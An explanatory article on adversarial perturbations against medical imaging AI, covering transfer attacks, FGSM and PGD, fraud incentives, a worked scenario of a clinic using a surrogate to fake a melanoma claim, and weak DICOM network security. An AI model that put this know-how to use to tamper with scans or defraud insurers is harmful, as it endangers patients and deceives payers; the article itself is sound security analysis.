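# Do adversarial perturbations made on natural-image or outside models fool medical imaging AI?

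## What is a transfer attack on a medical imaging model?

In a transfer attack, an attacker computes an adversarial perturbation on one model, the surrogate, and applies it to another, the target, which the attacker cannot inspect. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a model give a wrong output and usually not noticeable to a person. Researchers first showed the effect in deep networks that classify everyday photographs, and have since reproduced it in classifiers for chest X-rays, skin photographs, tissue slides and pictures of the retina. In many of these demonstrations, the attacker had a full copy of the classifier. Real attackers would seldom have one, because the target runs inside a hospital's or a company's systems, so they would have to use a surrogate.

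A transfer attack's chances of success depend on what the surrogate and target models have in common. Medical classifiers often share a lot with models that anyone can download because of how developers build them.

### A network that reads retinal photographs

Diabetes can damage the retina, and the damage shows in photographs of the back of the eye, for instance as small red dots. Doctors grade this condition, diabetic retinopathy, on a five-step scale: none, mild, moderate, severe, proliferative. At "moderate" the recommended care changes from a yearly check to closer follow-up, so what a screening programme mostly needs to know is whether the retinopathy is referable, meaning moderate or worse. (Some papers number the grades from 0 and write "2 and up"; others number them from 1 and write "3 and up". They mean the same eyes.)

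Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, trained a network for this task on 128,175 photographs, which a panel of 54 eye doctors had graded three to seven times each. They also counted one form of swelling at the centre of the retina as referable. They used Inception-v3, a convolutional network, which combines nearby pixels into local features and then combines those into features of the whole image. It has about 22 million adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes pixel intensities as input and outputs a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the eye is referable.

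Someone has to choose the score above which a patient is referred to a specialist. Gulshan and colleagues tried two thresholds. On one test set, the higher threshold caught 90.3% of referable cases and correctly cleared 98.1% of the rest, while the lower one caught 97.5% and cleared 93.4%. An attacker has to move an image's score across the threshold, so a clinic that lowers the threshold to miss fewer patients also reduces the change needed to get a healthy image referred.

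Researchers measure the network's performance independently of any threshold with the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Gulshan and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.991.

### Pre-training on photographs, fine-tuning on patients

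Their network started from the weights of the same network trained on ImageNet, a collection of roughly a million everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. This is called ImageNet pre-training. Developers then replace the last layer, which scores kinds of object, with one that scores a disease, and continue training on medical images, a step called fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, the network scores an image, a loss function measures how far the score is from the doctors' grade, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) described this method as close to universal in medical imaging. Newer projects sometimes pre-train on medical images instead. *Exploring the Transferability of a Foundation Model for Fundus Images* (2024) describes this approach for radiology, tissue slides and, more recently, retinal photographs.

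Pre-training on photographs helps surprisingly little. Raghu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, another standard convolutional network, to detect referable retinopathy. Its AUC was 0.964 when training started from random weights and 0.967 when it started from ImageNet weights. With only 5,000 training images, the difference was larger (0.922 versus 0.946), which is one reason hospitals with small collections still start from ImageNet weights. Pre-trained networks also reach their final accuracy sooner.

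Another finding in the same paper matters more to an attacker. Large networks change little during fine-tuning, and their lowest layers change least. Two hospitals that have never shared patient records may therefore run networks with similar lower layers, because both started from the same pretrained network, which anyone can download for free. However, Raghu and colleagues found that large networks also changed little when they started from random weights, so part of the effect comes from size. They found substantial reuse of photograph features only in the lowest couple of layers, so the two hospitals' networks may differ more in the higher layers, where the diagnosis is formed.

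### The perturbation and its budget

Write the image as a long list of numbers $x$, one for each colour value of each pixel, and the perturbation as a list $\delta$ of the same length. The altered image is $x + \delta$. The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$ (epsilon), is the largest change allowed to any single value:

$$|\delta_i| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } i.$$

A budget means nothing without its intensity scale. Ordinary image files store 256 grey levels, from 0 to 255, so 255 steps separate black from white. Networks usually receive these values on another scale. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, whose attacked retinal network serves as the running example here, used intensities from -1 to 1 and a budget of 0.02. That scale is 2 units wide, so one grey level is 2/255, or about 0.0078,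 and

$$\frac{0.02}{2/255} = 2.55 \text{ grey levels}.$$

A pixel at level 120 may thus move anywhere between 117.45 and 122.55, and saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file will round the result to a whole level. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same 0.02 would be 5.1 grey levels, twice as much. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, 2019) gives a budget of 0.02 for its attacks on retinal, chest and skin classifiers but doesn't state the scale, so the budget could mean either 2.55 or 5.1 grey levels. Other studies limit the overall size of the perturbation relative to the image instead of capping the change to each pixel, which makes budgets even harder to compare.

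Changing pixels by two or three grey levels can overturn a diagnosis because many small effects can add up, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose that a model multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the products. If the attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lowers every value that has a negative weight by $\epsilon$, every change increases the total. The total grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight, so the effect grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$.

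A colour photograph of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values. With a budget of 0.02 per value, an attacker can move the total by about 15,700 times the average weight. That is the same effect as flipping nearly 8,000 typical values between full black and full white, each in the most damaging direction. Random noise of the same strength moves the total far less, because its changes tend to cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not simple sums, behave enough like them for the same method to work when the input changes only slightly.

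### Two recipes: FGSM and PGD

In a deep network the weights no longer show directly which way to push a pixel. The gradient does. It lists, for every input value, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose slightly, and standard software computes it in one backward pass through the network. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses it once:

$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x;\theta), y)\big).$$

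Here $x$ is the original photograph and $x_{adv}$ the altered one. The network is $f$, its weights are $\theta$, and $f(x;\theta)$ is its score for the photograph. The true label is $y$, say "referable", and $L$ is the loss, which is large when the score disagrees with the label. $\nabla_x$ is the gradient with respect to the image. Unlike training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss, the attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or -1, and $\epsilon$ sets the size of the step, so almost every pixel value changes by exactly $\epsilon$, the full budget.

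One big step assumes that the best direction stays the same all the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and looks again after each:

$$x^{(i+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x^{(i)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(i)};\theta), y)\big)\Big).$$

The counter $i$ numbers the steps, $x^{(i)}$ is the image after $i$ of them, and $\alpha$ is the length of one step. The clip function pulls back any value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original $x$. With a budget of 0.02, a step of 0.01 and 20 steps, the settings that Bortsova and colleagues used, a pixel can reach its limit in two steps; the other eighteen give it the chance to turn round if the gradient changes its mind. (The "descent" in the name refers to the negative of the loss. The loss itself goes up.)

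Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe FGSM and PGD as two ways to search for the perturbation within the budget that makes the loss largest. FGSM takes one step, while PGD takes many. They restarted PGD up to 100,000 times from random points around the same image. The runs ended at different perturbations but very similar losses, with no outliers. Researchers therefore came to treat PGD as a fair test of how much damage an attacker with access to the model's gradients can do.

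### What the attacker knows

Both formulas contain $\theta$, the weights. Whose weights they are decides what kind of attack it is.

A white-box attack is computed on the target model itself. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines white-box access broadly, as full knowledge of the system, including its training data. It notes that the main reason to study such a strong attacker is to learn how a system performs in the worst case.

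In a query attack, the attacker doesn't have the target model's weights but can send it images and see its outputs. If the model returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the image and seeing how the scores change. If it returns only the final label, the attacker can still trace the boundary between "refer" and "do not refer". NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A computer can easily send that many, but a clinic that receives several hundred near-identical photographs of one eye might become suspicious.

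A transfer attack doesn't require any outputs from the target. The attacker puts a surrogate $f'$ with weights $\theta'$ into the formulas, computes the altered image on it and submits that image to the target. The attack works better the more closely the two networks' gradients align. To estimate the effect roughly, suppose the target's gradient is about equally large at every pixel and the surrogate gets its sign right at 60% of them. The changes at those pixels raise the target's loss and the changes at the other 40% lower it, so the loss rises by about a fifth as much as it would under a white-box FGSM attack. That may be enough, because the white-box attack raises the loss far more than it needs to. At 50% agreement, the changes cancel out and the loss doesn't rise. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) reports a consistent pattern in experiments with simple image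 classifiers, where the surrogates whose attacks transferred poorly also matched the target's gradient signs less often.

An attack can combine queries and transfer. The attacker in that paper uses about 2,000 queries to have the target label images, trains a surrogate on the labels, and attacks the surrogate. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reduced the number of queries to 800 and reached misclassification rates of 96.19% on a commercial Amazon classifier and 88.94% on one from Google. This kind of attacker has more access to the target than a pure transfer attacker, so the results should not count as evidence about someone who never queries the target.

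Many papers use "black-box" for both query attacks and transfer attacks, so readers can't tell from the term how much the attacker knows. For example, Finlayson and colleagues' black-box attacker computes the perturbation on a separately trained network of the same design as the target. This is a transfer attack in which the attacker has correctly guessed the target's design.

### Why an attack can push the AUC below 0.5

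An attack can push a classifier's AUC below 0.5, the value for random guessing, by reversing the order in which the classifier ranks diseased and healthy images. The formulas contain the true label $y$, so the attack lowers the scores of diseased eyes and raises those of healthy eyes. Suppose two diseased eyes score 0.9 and 0.7 and two healthy ones score 0.4 and 0.2. The diseased eye scores higher in all four diseased-healthy pairs, so the AUC is 1. If the attack moves the diseased eyes to 0.3 and 0.1 and the healthy ones to 0.8 and 0.6, the healthy eye scores higher in all four pairs and the AUC is 0. Finlayson and colleagues' white-box PGD attacks produced an AUC of 0.000 on retinal, chest and skin images.

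A classifier can have a very low AUC and still label many images correctly. When Finlayson and colleagues transferred their attack to the skin classifier, the AUC fell to 0.071, close to a full reversal, yet the classifier still labelled 37.9% of the images correctly. Suppose harmless moles score 0.4 after an attack and melanomas score 0.1. Every pair is in the wrong order, but with a threshold of 0.5 every harmless mole still gets the right label. A low AUC therefore does not tell you how many patients would receive a wrong answer. You need the attack success rate for that, which is the share of images on which the attack achieves its aim, though studies differ on which images they count. An AUC near zero also describes a test set in which the attacker has altered every image, rather than a clinic in which somebody tampers with a dozen scans.

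### Four situations under one loose name

People describe quite different attacks as coming "from natural images" or from "outside" models. These attacks differ in which model supplies the gradients and which images the attacker uses to compute the perturbation.

| Situation | Model that supplies the gradients | Images used to compute the perturbation | Transfer between models? |
|---|---|---|---|
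| (a) | A photograph model never trained on medical images | Usually the medical images to be altered | Yes |
| (b) | An ImageNet-pre-trained model fine-tuned on public medical data | Medical images | Yes |
| (c) | The medical target itself | Everyday photographs | No |
| (d) | A model trained on another hospital's data | Medical images | Yes |

Situation (a) requires the least from the attacker, who can start with a downloaded ImageNet network. This network has no output for retinopathy, so the label $y$ in the formulas has no meaning for it. The attacker has to raise some other loss, for instance by pushing the image away from the class the network first predicted, and hope that the perturbation also fools the medical model. This may work because the lower layers change little during fine-tuning, but changes in the higher layers make it less likely.

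In (b), the everyday photographs are used only to set the surrogate's starting weights. The surrogate has learned the medical task, so the attacker can use the formulas unchanged. Such a surrogate is not hard to obtain. The retinal images that Finlayson and colleagues used are public, and in *Reproduction study using public data*, a team without access to the original training set rebuilt the Gulshan network from published descriptions, using the same Inception-v3 design and image preparation.

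Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, studied (c). They fed everyday photographs to medical classifiers and used the classifiers' gradients to compute universal perturbations, each a single fixed pattern that works on most images. The attacker needs the medical model but no patient scans, which helps when medical images are confidential. Minagi and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes white-box access, but answer that developers often publish their models. Even if so, the attack requires full access to the target, so its success cannot show that a perturbation transfers from one model to another. Only (a), (b) and (d) involve transfer between models.

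In situation (d), data disparity, the surrogate and the target were trained on data from different patients. The surrogate may or may not have started from ImageNet weights. A case can fall under both (b) and (d), as when a surrogate trained on a public collection is used to attack a hospital's private model; the letters mark which feature an experiment tests. Researchers often imitate (d) by splitting one collection into two groups of patients, as Bortsova and colleagues did. This is a mild version, since a real second hospital would also have different cameras and a different mix of patients.

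Some experiments fit none of the four. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) measured transfer among seven networks on tissue, skin, retinal and chest images. They found average success rates between 84.5% and 100% among vision transformers, a newer design built on attention between image patches. But all seven networks, including the target, used ImageNet weights without fine-tuning, so none had learned to make a diagnosis. Curl and colleagues count an attack as successful when the network mislabels the altered image, and a network that never learned the medical labels would get many of them wrong even without an attack. Their figures describe how photograph models react to perturbed medical images, so they don't show how likely an attack is to fool a hospital's own classifier.

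## Who would gain from fooling medical imaging AI?

Payments in health care often depend on the diagnosis, so a doctor, drug company or insurer could profit when a diagnostic model gives the wrong one. Finlayson and colleagues made this argument in a preprint first posted in 2018, which also reported their attacks on retinal, chest and skin classifiers. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) then presented it to doctors and policymakers in the *Science* article *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning*.

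### The incentive argument

The argument has four premises. First, payers, meaning private insurers and public programmes such as Medicare, will rely on algorithms to decide what to pay for. Second, the providers who request payment, meaning doctors and hospitals, also supply the images. Third, under the fee-for-service system common in the United States, providers earn more when an image shows disease, because the finding justifies a procedure. Fourth, providers already adjust their billing records to get claims past payers' software, so altering an image would be a small further step.

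The preprint gives the most evidence for the last premise. A medical claim carries codes for the patient's diagnoses and for the services performed. In "upcoding", a provider bills for a more expensive service related to the one performed. Some doctors exaggerate how long an anaesthetic lasted. The preprint cites a finding that some physicians bill the highest allowable amount more than 90% of the time.

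Other cases are harder to condemn. The Endocrine Society, a professional body, advised doctors not to enter the code for metabolic syndrome when a patient has obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse the combination. It suggested coding the diseases that make up the syndrome instead, such as hypertension. A doctor who follows this advice enters only true codes but leaves out one that would probably get the claim refused.

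Estimates of medical fraud vary widely. The *Science* article puts it at $250 billion. *Adversarial Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* (Amerirad, Cattaneo and colleagues, 2023) cites an anti-fraud association's estimate of 3% of US health spending, which would have been about $100 billion of the $3.3 trillion spent in 2016. Neither figure separates out fraud that involves an image.

Billing habits are good evidence that people have a motive to fool medical AI, but weak evidence of how they would do it. Finlayson (2019), in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, defends treating code manipulation as an adversarial attack, arguing that many researchers now define an attack by the sender's intent and not by the technique. By that definition, a clerk who tries codes until the insurer pays is an attacker. The definition is reasonable, but it makes evidence about codes easy to mistake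 for evidence about images. There was no evidence of attacks on images, and the *Science* article acknowledges that nobody had yet found a cutting-edge adversarial attack in health care.

### One mole, one photograph, one claim

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues imagine an insurer that pays for a mole's removal only after running a photograph of it through a melanoma classifier. A clinic that wanted to bill for removing a harmless mole would take the photograph itself, so it would control every pixel of the file, as well as the camera angle, the diagnosis code and the notes. It would not have the classifier's weights, which rules out a white-box attack. It might never see a score, only an approval or a refusal attached to a named patient. A query attack would hardly be practical, because every query would be another claim for the same mole.

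That leaves a transfer attack. The clinic, or somebody who sells it the software, downloads an ImageNet network and fine-tunes it on public photographs of moles, such as the International Skin Imaging Collaboration's online collection, which Finlayson and colleagues used to train their own skin classifier. The clinic then uses PGD to alter its photograph of a mole until this surrogate labels the mole malignant, and files the claim. Finlayson and colleagues note that medical classifiers are built from only a few starting models, so the clinic has a fair chance of guessing the design of the insurer's model. But it can only test the altered photograph on that model by filing the claim.

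Borderline moles suit this attack best. Their scores lie close to the threshold, so even a perturbation that transfers weakly may push them across it. Specialists also disagree about such moles, so a human reviewer would struggle to prove the answer wrong. But the insurer's model would have approved some of these photographs unaltered, and the attack earns the clinic nothing in those cases.

When the attack fails, the insurer refuses a claim it would have refused anyway. The clinic loses little at first, but the altered file may stay on the insurer's systems as evidence. Suppose, as an invented example, that an excision pays $300, the attack works half the time, and exposure would cost the clinic $150,000. Each altered photograph then earns $150 on average, so the scheme loses money once the chance of exposure exceeds 1 in 1,000 per claim. A better surrogate model could at most double the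 income, but an insurer that re-examines old images could raise the chance of exposure many times over.

The preprint's example of a fraudster is a real Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. The preprint suggests that an insurer might introduce an image classifier to stop such a person, who could then fool it with perturbations. That is possible, but this doctor did not need to fool a classifier to perform those operations.

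### Drug trials and insurers

A drug company could gain far more from fooling a model once. Regulators sometimes accept measurements from images, such as tumour size on chest scans, as evidence that a cancer drug works. If a regulator required a model to make that measurement, a company could perturb the scans taken after treatment so that the tumours seemed to have shrunk. The preprint cites a median revenue of $1.67 billion per cancer drug four years after approval.

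The paper's experiments support this scenario less well than the skin scenario. Their classifiers chose between two labels, such as collapsed lung or no finding, while a trial would need a model that measures something. The paper also suggests that the company could escape detection even if it released the scans to the public. But a perturbation too small to see doesn't change how large the tumour looks, so the fraud would work only until a radiologist measured a sample of the scans by hand and got different results from the model.

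Insurers could also gain from an attack. In the preprint's eye-care example, the government requires an insurer to pay for surgery whenever a model confirms diabetic retinopathy, so the insurer perturbs mildly positive photographs to reduce the number of patients who qualify. If the insurer runs the model, it has the weights and can use a white-box attack, so evidence about whether perturbations transfer between models isn't relevant here.

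### Do payers' algorithms read images?

In 2019 Finlayson could find no insurer or regulator that used computer vision for approvals, and so called attacks on imaging systems hypothetical. Dental insurers have since adopted computer vision. One supplier, Pearl, sells software that compares what it detects in an X-ray with the treatment claimed and rates claims as strong, moderate or weak. InsuranceNewsNet's *Pearl AI Computer Vision Breakthrough*, a company press release, says the strongest claims are approved automatically and people review the others. Pearl later obtained a US patent on the method, according to Dental Products Report's *Pearl Granted Patent for AI Powered Claims Processing Tech*.

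Dentistry33's *Overjet launches the next evolution of Insurance Intelligence Platform* describes a second supplier, Overjet, whose software also automatically approves claims that meet an insurer's guidelines and marks up X-rays for the staff who review the rest. In *AI*, Overjet says its software covers more than 350 procedure codes and speeds up decisions for over 100 million insured people. MIT EECS's *Taking the guesswork out of dental care with artificial intelligence* lists Guardian and Delta Dental, two large US insurers, among Overjet's users. Most of this information comes from the sellers, but it is enough to show that the first premise now holds in dentistry, since software can read an X-ray supplied by a dentist and the claim can be approved without a person looking at it.

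Elsewhere in medicine, payers use AI heavily, but the link to images is weaker. Health insurers use it to help decide which treatments to approve in advance, as PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision* (2026) reports. Private plans that offer Medicare coverage do the same, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. In January 2026 traditional Medicare began a pilot called WISeR, which requires patients in six states to get advance approval for more than a dozen procedures. Private technology companies use AI to help review the requests.

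*WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, describes a pilot that aims to approve requests automatically wherever possible but requires a human clinician to review every refusal. This would suit a dishonest provider, because an attack might succeed without a person ever reviewing the request. However, the procedures include steroid injections in the spine, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds, and providers support their requests with visit notes and treatment histories as well as laboratory or imaging results. Even when a provider sends an imaging result, a classifier may not score the image. If the result is a radiologist's written report, it contains no image to perturb.

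### Attack or workaround?

Some people who deceive an insurer's model would be trying to help a patient. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues give the example of a physician whose patient badly needs a strong painkiller, but the insurer's model rates the prescription as too risky. The physician might enter codes or phrases chosen to lower the risk score.

In *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, Slee (2019) argues that the *Science* article pays too little attention to such cases. Slee defines a workaround as an input crafted to make a model correct a mistake, the opposite of an adversarial attack. Researchers can easily tell the two apart in a laboratory because they know the right label for each image. But when doctors disagree about a mole, nobody can say whether altering its photograph caused an error or corrected one.

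This affects the choice of defence. The *Science* article suggests that imaging devices store a hash of each image when they capture it. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if any pixel changes. Slee objects that such checks would stop workarounds along with attacks and reduce doctors to supervised data-entry staff. Slee thinks that treating billing as a security problem, with the doctor as the likely attacker, means adopting the insurer's point of view.

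WISeR supports Slee's concern about payers' motives. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the contractors earn a share of the spending they avert. In March 2026 the agency told one of them that its "denial patterns" raised questions. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, procedures that once took about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved.

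How much harm followed is less clear. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the programme's records. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) writes for the group that the records show widespread denials and reports of patient harm. Hanson notes that letters released later don't establish that any patient lost necessary care. Delays like these still give an otherwise honest doctor a reason to misstate facts on a form.

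Slee's objection is stronger for codes and text than for images. A hash prevents changes to an image's pixels after capture, which few honest doctors would need to make. A doctor who believes a mole is dangerous can still take another photograph, write a fuller note, or appeal. Slee's complaint that the *Science* article neglects attacks by insurers is fair, though the earlier preprint includes the eye-surgery example.

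### Simpler ways to cheat

A perturbation would be a poor first choice for most dishonest providers. Miscoding takes no technical skill, and a provider who is caught can call it an error or a matter of judgement. A provider caught using a perturbation could not plausibly call it an accident, and the *Science* article itself says that adding such noise to an image would be overt fraud.

Miscoding stops working when the insurer demands an image as proof. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues expect fraudsters to respond by sending images from other patients. Perturbations would become worthwhile only after insurers learn to check whose image they have received. In dentistry, Pearl's press release reports that one provider already used the same X-ray of a toothless mouth to get dentures approved for almost 40 patients, and that another submitted one patient's full set of X-rays 18 times. Pearl was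 launching a product that flags duplicate and near-duplicate images, so it had a reason to stress the problem, but the cases it describes are specific.

A duplicate check still misses another patient's X-ray if nobody has submitted it before. To catch that, the insurer must compare each image with earlier ones of the same patient. This can work because retinal photographs, X-rays and skin photographs are often distinctive enough to identify a person. Here a perturbation has an advantage over using another patient's image, because the altered image still comes from the right patient.

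Generative AI may remove that advantage. *Jekyll* (2021) explores generated medical images as a route to fraud. Software could add a disease to a patient's own scan while preserving the features that identify the patient. A human reviewer would also see the disease in the fake, whereas a dermatologist looking at a perturbed photograph sees a harmless mole. The attacker would not need a surrogate model, because a convincing picture of a melanoma should fool any classifier that recognises melanomas.

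Finlayson doubts that many doctors would submit outright fakes, for legal and moral reasons. The FAQ suggests that many would be comfortable with subtler steps, such as rotating an image or choosing the most favourable of several. For example, a clinic could take ten photographs of a mole, score them on its own surrogate model and submit the one with the highest score for cancer. This would help only if the insurer's model ranked the photographs similarly, so it depends on transfer just as a perturbation does. But the submitted photograph would be unaltered, so it would match a hash taken at capture. Of all the ways to exploit a surrogate, this seems the most likely to tempt an otherwise law-abiding practice.

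Amerirad and colleagues give the most detailed example of a false claim based on a perturbation. They imagine a woman with a benign tumour who submits a perturbed mammogram and collects the payment for a malignant one. They trained a convolutional network on 116 mammograms and rotated copies of them to separate benign from malignant tumours, then attacked it with PGD. Its accuracy fell from 95.9% on unaltered images to 69.1% with a perturbation budget of 0.005 and 51.2% with 0.010. If intensities run from 0 to 1, those budgets are about 1.3 and 2.6 grey levels.

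The experiment supports only part of that scenario. The researchers attacked their own network, with access that a claimant would lack. The accuracy figures combine errors in both directions, but only a change from benign to malignant would make a claimant money. Amerirad and colleagues also conclude that healthy people might submit fake claims, but their experiment left out the collection's 207 normal mammograms. They concede that an insurer is more likely to notice the fraud if it has other medical data about the patient, and a claim for cancer treatment would normally include plenty of such data.

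The AI-assisted insurance fraud in recent news is cruder. *AI is making health insurance fraud faster, cheaper and harder to detect* (Recamara, 2026) describes health insurers strengthening their defences against synthetic fraud. *Kennedys’ Needham on how AI is reshaping insurance fraud* (Hughes, 2026) lists AI-generated documents among the emerging threats to insurers in general. 15min's *Draudikai* reports that Lithuanian insurers are seeing more AI-forged photographs in damage claims.

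A search of news coverage for fake medical images in insurance claims found no confirmed case of an adversarial perturbation. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because the search was narrow and a fraudulent claim that succeeded this way would look like an ordinary approved claim.

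## Where could an altered image enter a hospital's or insurer's systems?

A chest X-ray passes through several computers between the scan and the bill. The scanner's workstation sends it to an archive, which sends a copy to the AI server. A radiologist writes a report, and the clinic may send the image or the report to a payer. Anyone who can change the file along the way could add a perturbation, but the access they need varies from point to point, as does the amount of processing the image still goes through before a model scores it.

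Hospitals store and send medical images in a format called DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), first published in 1993. Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *Is That Really My X-Ray?*. A DICOM file holds the pixels together with tags for details such as the patient's name, the date of birth and the device. The standard also defines commands that let one machine search another's records, fetch an image or store a new one. The calling machine identifies itself with a short name, sent in plain text, that anyone can copy. Requiring a proper login is optional, and many products ship with it switched off.

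### From the detector to the archive

The X-ray detector passes its readings to a workstation, typically a Windows PC, where a radiographer checks the image and sends it on. The radiographer could alter pixels here, and so could the hospital's IT staff, the manufacturer's service engineers, and an outsider who has infected the PC with malware.

The image then crosses the hospital network to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), the central archive from which radiologists retrieve scans. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, mapped this layout from product literature and their own surveys of hospitals. An attacker who controls the archive can alter any scan in it, while one who controls a single radiologist's computer can alter only the scans opened there. Cardiologists, surgeons and cancer doctors also load images from the archive, and an assistant who manages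 appointments often uses a PC connected to both the archive and the internet. To affect the diagnosis, an attacker has to alter the scan before the radiologist or the model reads it, which may be minutes after the patient leaves the table.

With one hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues tested its network. They placed a small device between a CT scanner's workstation and the archive, then scanned a medical dummy. The scan crossed the network twice, once unencrypted to a web viewer and once to the archive over a connection that was supposed to be encrypted. The researchers could read both copies. Within ten minutes they had also collected the passwords of more than 27 staff members.

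This was one hospital, and the researchers had physical access to the scanner room. But their enquiries suggested that hospitals commonly leave this internal traffic unencrypted, partly because old scanners and databases can't handle encryption and partly because people wrongly assume an archive doesn't need it if it isn't directly connected to the internet.

### The AI server, the report and the payer

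The AI server receives a copy of the X-ray, prepares it and runs the classifier. If an attacker altered only this copy, the radiologist would still see the clean original, and the only sign of tampering would be a model answer that didn't fit it. However, someone who can change files on the AI server can often change the score too, which is simpler and certain to work. A perturbation is therefore useful mainly to people who can reach the image but not the model or its output.

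Changing the image also achieves little once the radiologist has written "no pneumonia" in the report. An attacker with access to the reporting system would change the text instead.

Someone sending an altered image to an insurer doesn't have to break into anything. A clinic that supports a claim with an X-ray controls the file until it submits it, as does the clinic with the mole photograph. Patients sometimes carry their scans to another hospital on a disc, so they could alter the files too. Mirsky and colleagues note that insurance fraud would be much easier at a small clinic than in a hospital. Hospital network security would therefore do little to stop the dishonest providers described earlier.

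### What processing does to a perturbation

In most published attacks, the altered image goes straight into the network instead of passing through these systems first. Bortsova and colleagues state that they assume this, and they shrank their chest X-rays to 256 by 256 pixels before computing the attack. An attacker at the workstation or the archive would have to alter the full-size image, and the perturbation might not survive later processing.

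One of their control experiments suggests that processing can stop an attack by disturbing the arrangement of the pixel changes, even if it removes little of the noise. They transferred an FGSM perturbation with a budget of 0.02 to a chest X-ray network, and its AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.55. When they moved the same pixel changes to random positions, the AUC stayed at 0.75, so the damage comes from how the changes are arranged.

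A search for studies that measured how ordinary processing affects perturbations of medical images found none, so the best guide is some arithmetic.

Resizing probably matters most. A full-size chest X-ray can have about 2,000 by 3,000 pixels. If the AI server shrinks it to 256 by 256 by averaging, each new pixel combines about 92 old ones. Suppose the attacker has changed every old pixel by 2.55 grey levels, up or down, in a pattern that varies like random noise from one pixel to the next. Most of the changes cancel, and the typical change that remains is

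$$\frac{2.55}{\sqrt{92}} \approx 0.27 \text{ grey levels}.$$

But an attacker who knows the final size can avoid this loss by changing all 92 pixels in a block in the same direction, so that their average moves by the full 2.55 levels. An attacker who guesses the wrong size or cropping would avoid only part of the loss.

The next step is windowing, which is needed because X-ray detectors commonly record 4,096 or more levels of grey, while an ordinary image file has 256. Software picks a range of stored values, called the window, and stretches it over the 256 levels. If the window covers 2,000 stored levels, a change of 20 becomes 2.55 grey levels. If the AI server uses all 4,096 levels instead, the same change becomes about 1.25 grey levels, about half of what the attacker planned. Radiologists also adjust the window as they read, and narrowing it to 500 levels to study a faint shadow increases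 the change to about 10 grey levels, making it easier to see.

Converting an image to 8 bits rounds away changes smaller than half a grey level but has little effect on changes as large as those in most published attacks. A change of 2.55 levels becomes 3, and the 1.3-level change in the smaller mammogram attack described earlier becomes 1.

Lossless compression restores every pixel exactly, so the perturbation survives. Lossy compression, such as ordinary JPEG, discards fine detail, and a perturbation is largely fine detail. A clinic that has to upload JPEGs to an insurer's website would therefore have a harder time fooling the insurer's model than one that can send the original DICOM file. The clinic could still compress the altered image before uploading it and check on its surrogate model whether the attack works.

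All these steps hinder a careless attacker more than a careful one. They also give a transfer attacker more to guess, because the surrogate needs to copy the target's image preparation as well as its network.

### How many archives are open to the internet?

The security company CybelAngel searched for unprotected medical images for six months and found more than 45 million, which it reported in *More Than 45 Million Medical Images Openly Accessible Online* (2020). According to AuntMinnie's *45M medical images are accessible online*, the images were on more than 2,140 servers in 67 countries, with no encryption or password.

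Others have counted servers before and since. Ridley's *Unprotected DICOM servers remain a security risk* describes a Massachusetts General Hospital search that found more than 800 servers fully open to outside computers. *Millions of Patient Records at Risk* (Yazdanmehr, 2023) found 43.5 million exposed records with health information such as examination results. For *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, the security company TrendAI used a search engine for internet-connected devices.

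| Survey | Date | Servers found | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts General Hospital, in Ridley | 2016 | Nearly 2,800 | Unprotected DICOM servers, with no filter for decoys |
| CybelAngel | 2020 | Over 2,140 | DICOM servers and network drives with unprotected images |
| Yazdanmehr | 2023 | 3,806 | Public DICOM servers, filtered by an undisclosed method |
| TrendAI | Late 2025 | 3,627 | DICOM servers, filtered for decoys |
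| Yaben and colleagues | January 2026 | 3,979 | DICOM servers on five common ports, filtered by a published method |

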